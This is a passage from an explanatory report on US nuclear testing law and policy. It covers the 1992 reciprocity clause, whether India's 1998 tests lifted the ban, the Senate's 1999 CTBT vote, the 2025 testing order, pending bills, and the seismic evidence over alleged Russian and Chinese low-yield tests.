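The negotiators missed their deadline two days later. India wanted the nuclear powers to promise complete disarmament by a fixed date. It also objected to a clause that prevented the treaty from taking effect until certain named states, including India, had ratified it. Because the conference needed consensus, India could block the text. Australia then took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which could decide by vote and adopted it on 10 September. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

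The United Nations calendar explains this timing at least as well as the American law does. The General Assembly begins its annual session in September, when many heads of government come to New York. In a 7 June editorial that Levin had printed in the Record, the New York Times expected a text finished that month to be ready for signing at the Assembly in September. The negotiators' June deadline allowed for this.

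If negotiators had also missed 30 September, the talks could have continued. But the United States would have had to stop testing while its rivals remained legally free to test, so Washington had a reason to want them bound by then. The other governments had less to fear from a delay, because the law would restrain the United States whether or not they signed.

### How much the law explains

Supporters of the law gave it much of the credit. In the June 1996 debate, Hatfield said it had provided "significant momentum" towards the treaty. In a statement that Exon read to the Senate, O'Leary said the moratorium had made "a significant contribution" to American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy claimed it had convinced the other four nuclear powers that a ban would serve their security.

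They were all defending the law against an amendment to repeal it, so they had reason to praise its results. O'Leary's statement is the most useful, because she had taken part in the 1993 decision and ran the department that would have conducted the tests. But it concerns non-proliferation in general and does not show that the law changed another government's position.

Kennedy's claim is too strong. Russia and France had stopped testing before Congress acted, and Britain could not test without the Nevada site. American restraint may have helped keep Russia from testing, as O'Leary argued in 1993, but France resumed testing while the American moratorium was in force, and China continued until July 1996.

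The law's requirement of a plan for a treaty is also weak evidence that the law helped to bring the treaty about, because Clinton had to send a plan only if he wanted to test. The date in that requirement had more influence than the plan, since the administration built its own policy around that date.

The end of the Cold War removed the largest obstacle to a test ban. Medalia notes that it reduced the need for improved warheads and increased the pressure for a ban. In the 14 June editorial that Levin also submitted, the Washington Post argued that a ban became possible "only when the Cold War ended". But the United States went on testing for nine months after the Soviet Union dissolved, so the Soviet collapse can explain why a treaty was possible in the 1990s but not why American testing stopped when it did.

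The Russian and French moratoria do more to explain the treaty, because they gave Congress its reason to act. Part of their effect therefore came through the law. On their own they had not persuaded Bush to stop testing, just as Gorbachev's moratorium had not persuaded Reagan.

Clinton's support for a test ban matters most in judging what would have happened without the law. He had campaigned for a complete ban, so he would probably have sought a treaty without instruction from Congress. But he did not oppose all further tests when he took office, and in 1993 he at first leaned towards conducting all the tests the law allowed.

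The law changed the choice Clinton faced. Testing had already stopped when he became President, and the law's conditions left his officials with few tests they could justify. Without the law, the tests already in preparation could have gone ahead unless he stopped them. The documents and recollections from 1993 are better evidence for this effect than for any influence on the governments in Geneva.

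The NPT promise is the strongest rival explanation for the treaty's date, because it would have put pressure on all five powers to finish in 1996 even if Congress had never acted. But the promise might have been harder to obtain if the United States had been testing in Nevada when the NPT's members met. Without the law, Clinton would probably still have pursued a treaty, but after more American tests, and he might have sought to allow explosions of up to one kiloton, as most of his agencies had wanted in 1993.

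## Has the ban been lifted, and what restrains American testing now?

The ban on American tests probably ended on 11 May 1998, when India exploded nuclear devices underground in Rajasthan. Subsection (f) lifts the ban as soon as any foreign state conducts a nuclear test after the date it sets, and India's tests came after that date. China's last test, in July 1996, came two months before it and so did not affect the ban.

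The ban had then been in force for about 19 months. The four other recognised nuclear powers, Russia, China, France and Britain, had all refrained from testing during that time, but their restraint did not preserve it. India had built its bomb with China and Pakistan in mind, and its tests had little bearing on whether the United States needed to test. The tests still ended the ban, because its sponsors had widened the trigger to cover a test by any foreign state.

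India tested again on 13 May, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. North Korea conducted six tests between October 2006 and September 2017. On a plain reading, the ban had already ended, so these later tests had no effect on it.

### What officials and scholars say about it

On 13 May 1998 Clinton formally determined that India had detonated a nuclear device, a finding that subsection (f) does not require. He made it under a different law, and it triggered the sanctions that John Glenn had described to the Senate in 1995.

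The Congressional Research Service's December 2025 briefing suggests, but does not state, that the ban has lapsed. It quotes the reciprocity clause and adds in the next sentence that several foreign states have tested since 1996. It also calls the present halt "voluntary", which would be wrong if a statute still required it.

The Federation of American Scientists also holds that a President has the legal authority to resume testing "for political or other reasons", and therefore urges Congress to change the clause. The Pentagon's 2020 handbook on nuclear weapons supports this reading. It describes notifying Congress if a warhead developed an urgent fault that required a test, whereas the Pentagon would have to ask Congress to change the law if the ban were in force.

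The U.S. Code still prints the clause as current law, but this is weak evidence that the ban remains in force, because the Code's editors do not remove a conditional rule when its condition is met. The Washington Times assumed the ban was still in force when it reported in December 2025 that a new defence act would end it, but the newspaper overlooked that the act's wording was not new.

### Whether Congress revived the ban

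A better argument for the ban's survival is that Congress re-enacted the clause in January 2013 and again in December 2025. Courts usually assume that Congress means its laws to have some effect. If the 1998 tests counted against the 2013 version, that ban would have ended as soon as it began. A court could avoid that result by reading the re-enacted clause as a new ban that only a later foreign test could lift.

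The text makes this reading difficult. Congress kept the date of 30 September 1996 when it could have chosen a new one, although foreign states had tested after that date. The 2013 version also had another purpose, which was to combine the ban on underground tests and the bar on funds for atmospheric testing in one section. Courts generally presume that this kind of reorganization does not change the substance of the law.

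Whether the 2013 act started a new count soon stopped mattering, because President Barack Obama signed it on 2 January and North Korea tested on 12 February. The question still matters for the 2025 act, because no state has carried out a confirmed test since 2017. The table shows how long each version would have bound the United States if every enactment started a new count.

| Version of the clause | First confirmed foreign test afterwards | Length of the ban on this theory |
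|---|---|---|
| 1992 law, in force from 1 October 1996 | India, 11 May 1998 | About 19 months |
| Defence act for 2013, signed 2 January 2013 | North Korea, 12 February 2013 | 41 days |
| Defence act for 2026, signed 18 December 2025 | None by December 2026 | Still in force |

Anyone who believes that re-enactment revives the ban must therefore conclude that American testing is illegal today. The argument is weak for the 2025 act too, because the U.S. Code shows that the act renumbered the clause and kept its wording. President Donald Trump had ordered new tests seven weeks before he signed the act, so Congress knew that the question mattered, yet it did not change the date. The more likely reading is that the ban lapsed in 1998 and has not returned, but opponents of a test now have a legal argument that they lacked before December 2025.

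### The Senate's vote of 1999 and Russia's step of 2023

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have replaced the lapsed ban with a permanent one. Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1997. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and one "present". The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, so it fell 19 votes short.

In 1996, Jon Kyl warned of a gap before the treaty entered into force. That gap has lasted 30 years so far, but India's tests lifted the prohibition that worried him. Since the Senate's vote, no treaty in force has specifically forbidden the United States to test underground at up to 150 kilotons, and on the likelier reading, no statute has either.

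The American signature on the test ban treaty still has some legal force. The duty Carl Levin cited in 1996, not to defeat the purpose of a signed treaty, lasts until a state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The Senate's vote did not cancel the signature, and no President has withdrawn it. But the first Trump administration said in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that it would not seek ratification, and a government lawyer could argue that this statement ended the duty. Other governments would probably dispute that, but they could not easily take the United States to court, so the duty mostly adds to the diplomatic damage a test would do.

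The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and 35 have. Of the other nine, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, while remaining a signatory. President Vladimir Putin presented this as matching the American position. In September 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said that the country still observed its own voluntary moratorium, according to Moskva 24's *МИД заявил, что Россия продолжает соблюдать добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания* (2026).

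Russia's step changed its legal position more than its conduct. Russia and the United States, the two countries with the most test experience, are now in the same legal position. Each has signed the treaty but is not bound by ratification, and each can end its moratorium by its own decision.

### Why no American test followed

When India and Pakistan tested, American policy no longer depended on what other countries did, because Clinton had dropped that condition in January 1995. Later Presidents kept the halt, and the nuclear policy reviews of 2018 and 2022 repeated the commitment.

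US policy came closest to changing in May 2020, when newspapers reported that officials in the first Trump administration had discussed a test. Some thought a test would help negotiate a three-way arms deal with Russia and China. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration then reaffirmed the moratorium, as did the Biden administration.

**The laboratories have not asked for tests.** Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of American strategic forces must assess whether the warheads are safe and reliable. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains warheads, said in August 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to test. The laboratories rely instead on stockpile stewardship, which had included 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024. In these experiments, explosives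 compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA plans to carry out three a year by the end of the decade.

The annual findings deserve some weight because a director who hid a serious fault would be taking a grave risk, but they come from institutions that are funded to do the work that replaces testing. For fiscal 2026, NNSA requested $4.2 billion for the research and engineering part of its weapons work alone, $1.1 billion more than the year before. The findings also concern existing warheads, and simulations are most reliable for designs close to those the laboratories once tested. Some analysts fear that work on new designs will lead to demands for explosive tests.

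**A test would take months or years to prepare.** Official policy since 1993 has been to remain able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. Under a 2022 Biden directive, the laboratories are expected to be able to explode a warhead from the existing stockpile within 36 months, with only limited instruments to record the result. The directive assumes the government can overcome "current barriers" in laws and regulations.

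A 2012 National Academies of Sciences study found that environmental, health and safety rules delayed a test more than engineering or the condition of the equipment did. NNSA maintains that the President could declare a national emergency and waive the statutes and regulations in the way. But it says this when discussing safety and environmental rules, so it is doubtful whether the power would extend to a ban on testing itself.

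A President who wanted only a political signal could test sooner. The Energy Department told Congress in 2011 that a small test for political reasons would take six to ten months. A test meant to impress a rival needs a shaft, a warhead and enough containment to keep the radioactivity underground. A scientific test also needs detectors, cables and people who know how to use them, and few of those who worked on the test of September 1992 are still at the laboratories.

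Money is the smaller obstacle. In 2003 Sandia National Laboratories estimated that one underground test would cost $76 million to $84 million, which the Federation of American Scientists converts to $132 million to $146 million today. That is less than one per cent of the $27.4 billion that the administration requested for NNSA's weapons work in fiscal 2027. But NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal 2010. It relies on subcritical experiments and other research to maintain the necessary skills, and nobody can be sure how well that works until it attempts a test.

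**If nuclear testing resumed, rivals would probably learn more than the United States.** The United States has carried out 1,054 tests by its own count, including 24 with Britain, while China has carried out 45. It also recorded many of its tests with fibre-optic cables and other instruments that its rivals lacked. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that new American tests would free Russia and China to test and so catch up. Specialists quoted in the Defense News article *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would test if the United States did.

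The argument that American restraint protects the American lead depends on two assumptions. The first is that a country with few test results learns more from each extra test than a country with many. This is likely true of China but less clear for Russia, which has the results of the Soviet tests. The second is that an American test would lead other countries to test when they otherwise would not. If China were going to test anyway, American restraint would not protect the lead. No recognised nuclear power has openly tested since 1996, though, and Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would "respond in kind" if others did.

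Advocates of testing compare the American arsenal with those of its rivals. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of the Russian and Chinese arsenals combined. The laboratories' confidence does not fully answer him, because their annual assessments cover existing weapons and he was writing about future ones. His case is weaker on how Russia and China would respond, because the American lead in testing experience is worth most while everyone has stopped testing.

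Renewed testing also faces opposition at home. In May 2025 the Nevada Legislature voted unanimously to urge the federal government to keep the moratorium, and a resolution in the Utah Legislature cites that vote with approval. The United States conducted 928 of its nuclear tests at the Nevada site, and people in both states were exposed to fallout from the early ones.

### The order of October 2025

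On 29 October 2025 Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the "Department of War" (his administration's name for the Defense Department) to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He said the process would begin immediately.

The order named the wrong department for nuclear tests, which the Energy Department carries out, while the military tests the missiles that would deliver warheads. Russia had announced a flight of a nuclear-powered cruise missile days before, so the order could have meant missile launches, nuclear explosions or both. Arms control podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that later statements by the Vice President and the Defense Secretary did not settle which it meant.

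Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would carry out the tests, told Fox News on 2 November that they were "system tests", which would test the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. But in a CBS interview broadcast the same day, Trump said that Russia and China were testing in secret and that the United States would test as other countries did. In mid-December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether or how policy would change.

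As of December 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing. In the best-known activity at the Nevada site, NNSA set off a large chemical charge underground on 30 September 2026 to improve the country's ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a "decoupled" test, in which a country muffles a nuclear explosion by firing it inside a large underground space. American officials accuse China of testing in secret, and the experiment fits a policy of monitoring such tests at least as well as a policy of matching them.

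In October the administration was also seeking an arrangement with China for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

If the laboratories had begun preparing a full test on the day of the order, the official schedule would allow it between October 2027 and October 2028, so the absence of a test so far does not prove that the President has dropped the idea. A quick political test begun the same day could have been ready by the end of August 2026, on the Energy Department's estimate, so the lack of one suggests that nobody has seriously ordered it.

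Russia has taken the order literally. In September 2026 its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called the order a direct threat to the moratorium, according to Taisiya Zakharova's report for the broadcaster Vesti, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The spokeswoman repeated Putin's position from November 2025 that Russia did not plan to abandon its obligations under the treaty but would respond if the United States or another party tested. In November 2026 the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that nuclear testing could resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would then take suitable measures, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

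### "Equal basis" and the 1992 clause

Trump's order and the 1992 clause both tie American testing to what other countries do. The clause prohibits American tests unless another country tests, but in his order Trump assumes that others are already testing and treats this as a reason for the United States to do the same.

Taken literally, the order also contains a limit that the clause lacks, because testing on an equal basis implies that the United States should do no more than its rivals do. If Russia and China are not setting off nuclear explosions, the United States should not either, and if they are conducting very small ones, American explosions should also be very small.

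In practice the limit is weak, because Trump did not specify whether the number of tests, their size, their purpose or the knowledge gained from them had to be equal. A President who thought rivals had gained ground since 1996 could call a long series of tests equal. The order also has no starting date, so it is unclear whether Cold War tests count. If they do, the United States is already far ahead of any other country.

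Only Congress, which wrote the clause, can change it. Trump, by contrast, can reinterpret his order in an interview or drop it without telling anyone, as Eisenhower let his 1958 conditions drift.

The order is most dangerous in combination with Russia's policy. Each government says it will match the other, which should keep both from testing if they agree on the facts. But if Washington believes that Russia has secretly set off a tiny explosion, and Moscow denies it, both could end up testing while claiming only to follow the other. Washington would see its own test as matching Russia's, but Moscow would see it as the first nuclear test by a major power in 30 years and, under Putin's stated policy, would test in response.

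In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks published by the Arms Control Association, the group's director, Daryl Kimball, predicted such a chain reaction. He named American public and congressional opposition as the obstacle to resumed testing and did not mention the 1992 law. The omission suggests that he does not think the law still forbids testing, since he has campaigned for the treaty for decades and would have had good reason to cite a ban in force.

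### Bills in Congress

Within a week of Trump's order, Democrats had introduced three bills to restrain him.

The U.S. Senate's *No Nuclear Testing Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, would bar federal spending on explosive nuclear tests. Congress used the same method to restrict testing in 1992. The American Institute of Physics' bill-tracker page, *No Nuclear Testing Act of 2025* (2025), lists eight co-sponsors, seven Democrats and one independent.

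The *RESTRAIN Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), proposed by Dina Titus, who represents Las Vegas, would replace the reciprocity clause with a ban on all U.S. nuclear explosions, whatever other countries did. Subcritical experiments could continue. A foreign test would no longer allow the President to resume testing, but the law would also give rivals no reason to refrain from testing.

The *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025), which Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada introduced, is much like Steven Horsford's amendment of June 2026. The bill would require Congress to approve any test, with two-thirds of all senators in favour. It would count only foreign tests conducted after its enactment, so the explosions of 1998 to 2017 would no longer count. This is the simplest fix to the 1992 clause, and it makes most sense if the sponsors believed that those explosions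 had already lifted the ban.

If the President asked for permission to test on technical grounds, the committees would have 60 days to act and the Senate could debate for at most ten hours. These limits would not apply to a request based on a foreign test, so a committee could block it by not acting. The bill would thus make it easier to test in response to a faulty warhead than in response to a rival's test, whereas the 1992 clause allowed for foreign tests but not for faults.

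The two-thirds rule would require 67 votes in a full Senate, a number the test ban treaty failed to reach in 1999. A later Congress could still repeal the rule by an ordinary law if the President signed it. Horsford proposed such a rule in a 2020 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2020) and offered it again for the 2027 defence bill.

The other attempts to use that bill were more modest. Titus proposed a report on whether American tests would lead other nuclear states to test, and how much those states would gain. In committee, Pat Ryan, a Democrat from New York, offered an amendment on testing but withdrew it, according to Salem (2026) in *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others*.

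The committee's bill gave NNSA $27.6 billion for weapons work, but the nuclear provisions listed in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) neither forbid explosive tests nor set aside money for them. The House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* describes additions on tracing nuclear materials and on buying American uranium, but none on testing.

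The parties are further apart on testing than they were in 1992, when 17 Republican senators voted for the moratorium. Any of these bills not enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

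## What counts as a nuclear test, and who decides that a rival has conducted one?

The 1992 law does not define "nuclear test." The omission caused no trouble in May 1998, because India announced its tests. A definition matters when a state denies having tested, or when an explosion is so small that governments disagree about whether to call it a test.

### From subcritical experiments to full explosions

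A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each split causes, on average, fewer than one further split, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. If the average is more than one, the reaction is supercritical and grows until the heat blows the material apart.

A nuclear chain reaction grows so fast that designers who want a tiny release of energy can miss badly. American scientists once set the limit for hydronuclear experiments at the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. A kiloton is about 550,000 times that, but if the number of atoms splitting doubles at each step, the release grows from four pounds to a kiloton in 19 doublings, which take well under a millionth of a second. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, describes a 1957 American safety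 test that unexpectedly released the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT and forced an evacuation of part of the Nevada site.

A state can learn more from a nuclear test with a higher yield. The table draws on a 2012 National Academies study, as summarised by Stanford University's Hoover Institution and by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

| Experiment | Nuclear yield, in TNT | What a state could gain |
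|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | No self-sustaining reaction | Data on plutonium under pressure, for computer models |
| Hydronuclear | Up to about 2 kilograms | Safety checks, some help with design codes and simple fission weapons |
| Very small explosion | 1 to 100 tons | Partial checks of design codes, low-yield weapons |
| Small explosion | 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Better implosion designs, proof that compact weapons work |
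| Full test | Several kilotons or more | New types of strategic weapon |

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions without defining them. Liang writes that the negotiating states all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical reaction. A group of senior figures advising the treaty's organisation also said in a statement (CTBTO, 2019) that every signatory shares this zero-yield understanding. Rodgers and Bermudez reply that no agreed definition exists and that the line is technically hard to draw. Both views can be true, because governments can accept a standard without agreeing on how to measure compliance.

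Each state sets the terms of its own moratorium. The United States applies the zero-yield standard, as do Britain and France, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia and China say they observe moratoria, but the Hoover Institution notes that neither has specified what it considers a test or referred to zero yield.

Russia's moratorium began in 1991, and in 1995 Moscow still wanted the treaty to permit explosions of up to ten tons. Russian scientists could have carried out very small explosions in those years without thinking they had broken the moratorium. American scientists had done something similar with hydronuclear experiments during the halt of 1958–61.

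Congress wrote the reciprocity clause three years before Clinton adopted the zero-yield standard, and as late as 1995 Harry Reid told the Senate that hydronuclear experiments were "not nuclear tests". If he was right, a Russian hydronuclear experiment after September 1996 would have left the American ban in place, whereas under the zero-yield standard it would have lifted the ban.

### How outsiders detect a test

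An underground explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock and sends out strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to judge what caused a tremor.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the main international monitoring network, with 307 of 337 planned facilities in operation. The network uses seismometers, underwater microphones, sensors for low-frequency sound in the air, and stations that sample the air for radioactive material. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said in a statement on 6 February that the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield (CTBTO, 2026). It detected all six North Korean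 tests.

Specialists can detect explosions better at known test sites, where they have recordings of earlier ones. They search for a signal with the same shape as an old one, even when background noise nearly hides it. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, puts the improvement at about a factor of ten. Liang cites two researchers at the Livermore laboratory who think the method may reveal explosions of a few tons or less.

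A seismometer cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. Radioactive gas can show that an explosion was nuclear if it escapes and someone collects it in time. Satellites show evidence of preparation, such as tunnels, drilling rigs and new buildings, but not whether a later experiment went supercritical. In a hydronuclear experiment, the nuclear energy released can be smaller than the energy of the chemical explosion that drives it, so these methods are unlikely to provide proof from outside the country.

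A state can also muffle a larger test by "decoupling" it, which means exploding the device in the middle of a large cavity. The pressure spreads over the cavity walls and shakes the rock far less than in an ordinary underground test, where rock surrounds the device closely and carries much of the shock outward. The largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, made a test look 70 times smaller. Liang reports an expected factor of 20 to 40 in harder rock, which would make a 500-ton explosion look like one of about 12 to 25 tons.

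Decoupling is difficult and risky. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means digging out some 33,500 cubic metres of rock and hiding the spoil from satellites. The volume grows in proportion to the yield, so ten kilotons would need ten times as much digging. Radioactive gas may also leak through cracks in hard rock. The National Academies panel added that a country could not be sure in advance how much the cavity would muffle the explosion.

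### The tremor of August 1997

The clearest false alarm came while the American ban was still in force. On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its test site. American intelligence had already noticed activity at the site, and officials suspected a nuclear test. They asked Russia to explain, and it denied having conducted one.

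More careful analysis placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. A smaller tremor had followed a few hours later in about the same place, as aftershocks do. A panel of outside experts reviewed the evidence for the CIA, and in early November the government dropped the charge, concluding that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity on the islands.

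The suspicion had lasted about 11 weeks. If the tremor had been a Russian test, subsection (f) would have lifted the American ban that August, almost nine months before India's tests did. Clinton did not want to test and sent the treaty to the Senate the following month. A President who wanted to end the ban could have cited the tremor, since the law did not require him to wait for the experts or certify anything.

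Other alarms ended sooner. In September 2017, three weeks after North Korea's last test, China's earthquake agency reported a "suspected explosion" there, but a South Korean official thought the tremor was natural. The CTBTO's head judged it unlikely to be man-made, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'*. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 tremor occurred near Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its seismic waves more closely resembled those of past earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. That tremor was strong enough for many stations to record, whereas the present disputes concern much weaker signals or none at all.

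### The charges against Russia

In May 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests. The State Department has since said in its yearly compliance reports that some Russian activities "have demonstrated a failure to adhere to the zero-yield standard". Russia denies this.

The published charge identifies no particular explosion, so outsiders have nothing to check. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles and podcasts by specialists, attributes the 2019 conclusion to the American intelligence community "or a portion of it", which leaves open whether all the agencies agreed. The agencies may well have good secret evidence, but no outside body has confirmed the charge, and the CTBTO's network was not built to detect releases this small.

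The National Academies panel thought that hydronuclear tests could help Russia somewhat to maintain or modernise its arsenal, because Russia had long experience with them, but that they were unlikely to give it new strategic weapons. If the American charge is correct, Russia has broken the zero-yield standard for a fairly modest gain.

### The charges against China

American suspicions of China were vaguer at first. In August 2019 the State Department said China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but did not accuse it of violating the treaty. In the next year's report, the department raised concerns about secrecy at Lop Nur and about chambers for containing explosions. The Wall Street Journal took the report to mean that China might be testing secretly, which Arms Control Wonk considers an overstatement. As late as April 2025,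 the department reported no new problems with any country's moratorium.

The accusation became specific on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. In the official text of his speech, DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he also accused China of preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He said that Trump's order to test "on an equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests of this kind.

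His colleague Christopher Yeaw published some of the evidence on 17 February. A seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Yeaw declined to say whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996. By these magnitudes, the weakest of them moved the ground about 140 times as much as the 2020 tremor.

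Floyd said on 6 February that his network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. In a second CTBTO (2026) statement, on 17 February, he added that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were so far below 500 tons that the data alone could not show their cause. The two statements are compatible because the network can record a tremor without identifying its cause.

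The second tremor complicates Yeaw's account of a single explosion. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that a pair of tremors can come from an explosion and the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. Floyd's coordinates are nearly 60 kilometres apart, too far for an explosion and the collapse that follows it. But analysts cannot locate such weak events precisely, so the distance is only weak evidence against that explanation.

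NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, found the same signal. The signal's compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science, thought a chemical explosion of a few tons could also have caused the tremor.

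Kitov reprocessed three days of recordings from the region and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. Universal Time, so he suspects most came from mining. The alleged test, at 9:18, falls within those hours. Yeaw says the signal does not fit a mining blast, but an analyst has to rule out the many other small tremors that Kitov found.

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite photographs of one tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, though China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in a tunnel without leaving visible traces. Longer-term evidence supports the American suspicion somewhat better. China has added tunnels, drilling rigs and housing at Lop Nur, and with only 45 acknowledged tests it has more to learn from new ones than its rivals do. This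 gives China the means and a motive to test, but does not show that it conducted the alleged June test.

The size of the alleged explosion is just as uncertain. Yeaw put it at ten tons if China had not muffled it, while the method in the National Academies study gives about 20. If China did muffle it, a technique called decoupling, the true yield could have been 200 to 800 tons in hard rock and up to 1,400 in salt. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the salt-lake geology of Lop Nur suitable for decoupling, but Liang notes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock. The estimate also affects American policy, because a test to match the alleged Russian ones would have a yield of up to two kilograms, while one to match even the lowest estimate for China would be 5,000 times larger.

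China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" on 11 February and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume testing. Two weeks later it repeated the denial and said China honours its moratorium (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026). But it did not comment on the tremors themselves (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, thinks China's own seismometers probably recorded enough to settle the matter. Publishing those recordings would be a stronger reply than another denial.

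The dispute remains unresolved. The test ban treaty provides for inspectors who could search a site for hidden cavities by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface. Inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by both the United States and China. The inspectors would also be looking for traces of an event that happened more than six years ago.

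### The September 2026 experiment and the talks on site visits

The American chemical explosion of 30 September 2026 was meant to make such disputes easier to settle. NNSA set it off in P Tunnel at the Nevada site, with seismometers and sensors for sound and electromagnetic signals placed around it. NNSA also released tracer substances to help scientists learn how gas from an underground explosion reaches the surface. It plans to use the measurements to improve its models of decoupled explosions.

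When it announced the experiment, the agency treated China's alleged 2020 test as fact. Singh (2026) reported both the accusation and China's denial in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*. Better models may allow American analysts to reexamine the 2020 recordings, but a new analysis by the government that made the accusation is unlikely to persuade Beijing.

Visits could help more. CNN reported on 6 October 2026 that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities. Atwood and Winkie write that the Trump administration was pushing for the visits, but China first raised the idea earlier in the year, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The talks covered test sites as well as both countries' weapons laboratories, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). They were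 informal, took place mostly around meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers, and had produced no agreement. Reuters could not confirm CNN's report. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, did not discuss visits when they met in September, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026).

A laboratory tour would reveal little about testing. It would be more useful to let countries bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments, as the head of NNSA offered to do in June 2023. Visitors could then check that an experiment had not become supercritical, which is impossible with a distant seismometer. A state could still test secretly at a time or place without visitors.

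### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good monitoring system can give mostly false alarms if secret tests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival tests secretly in 5 per cent of years. Monitoring detects 90 per cent of those tests but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without a test.

In 1,000 such years, the rival tests in 50, and monitoring catches 45. The other 950 years are quiet, and 95 of them bring a false alarm. That makes 140 alarms, of which 45 are real, so an alarm means a real test only about 32 per cent of the time:

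0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.32

The result depends heavily on how often one thinks the rival tests. An official who believes it tests in 30 per cent of years would put the probability that the same alarm is real at about 79 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about the quality of the instruments and still disagree about whether a tremor was a test. A detection rate of 90 per cent is also far too high for very small explosions. If monitoring caught only 20 per cent of them, with the same rate of false alarms, an alarm would be real less than 10 per cent of the time.

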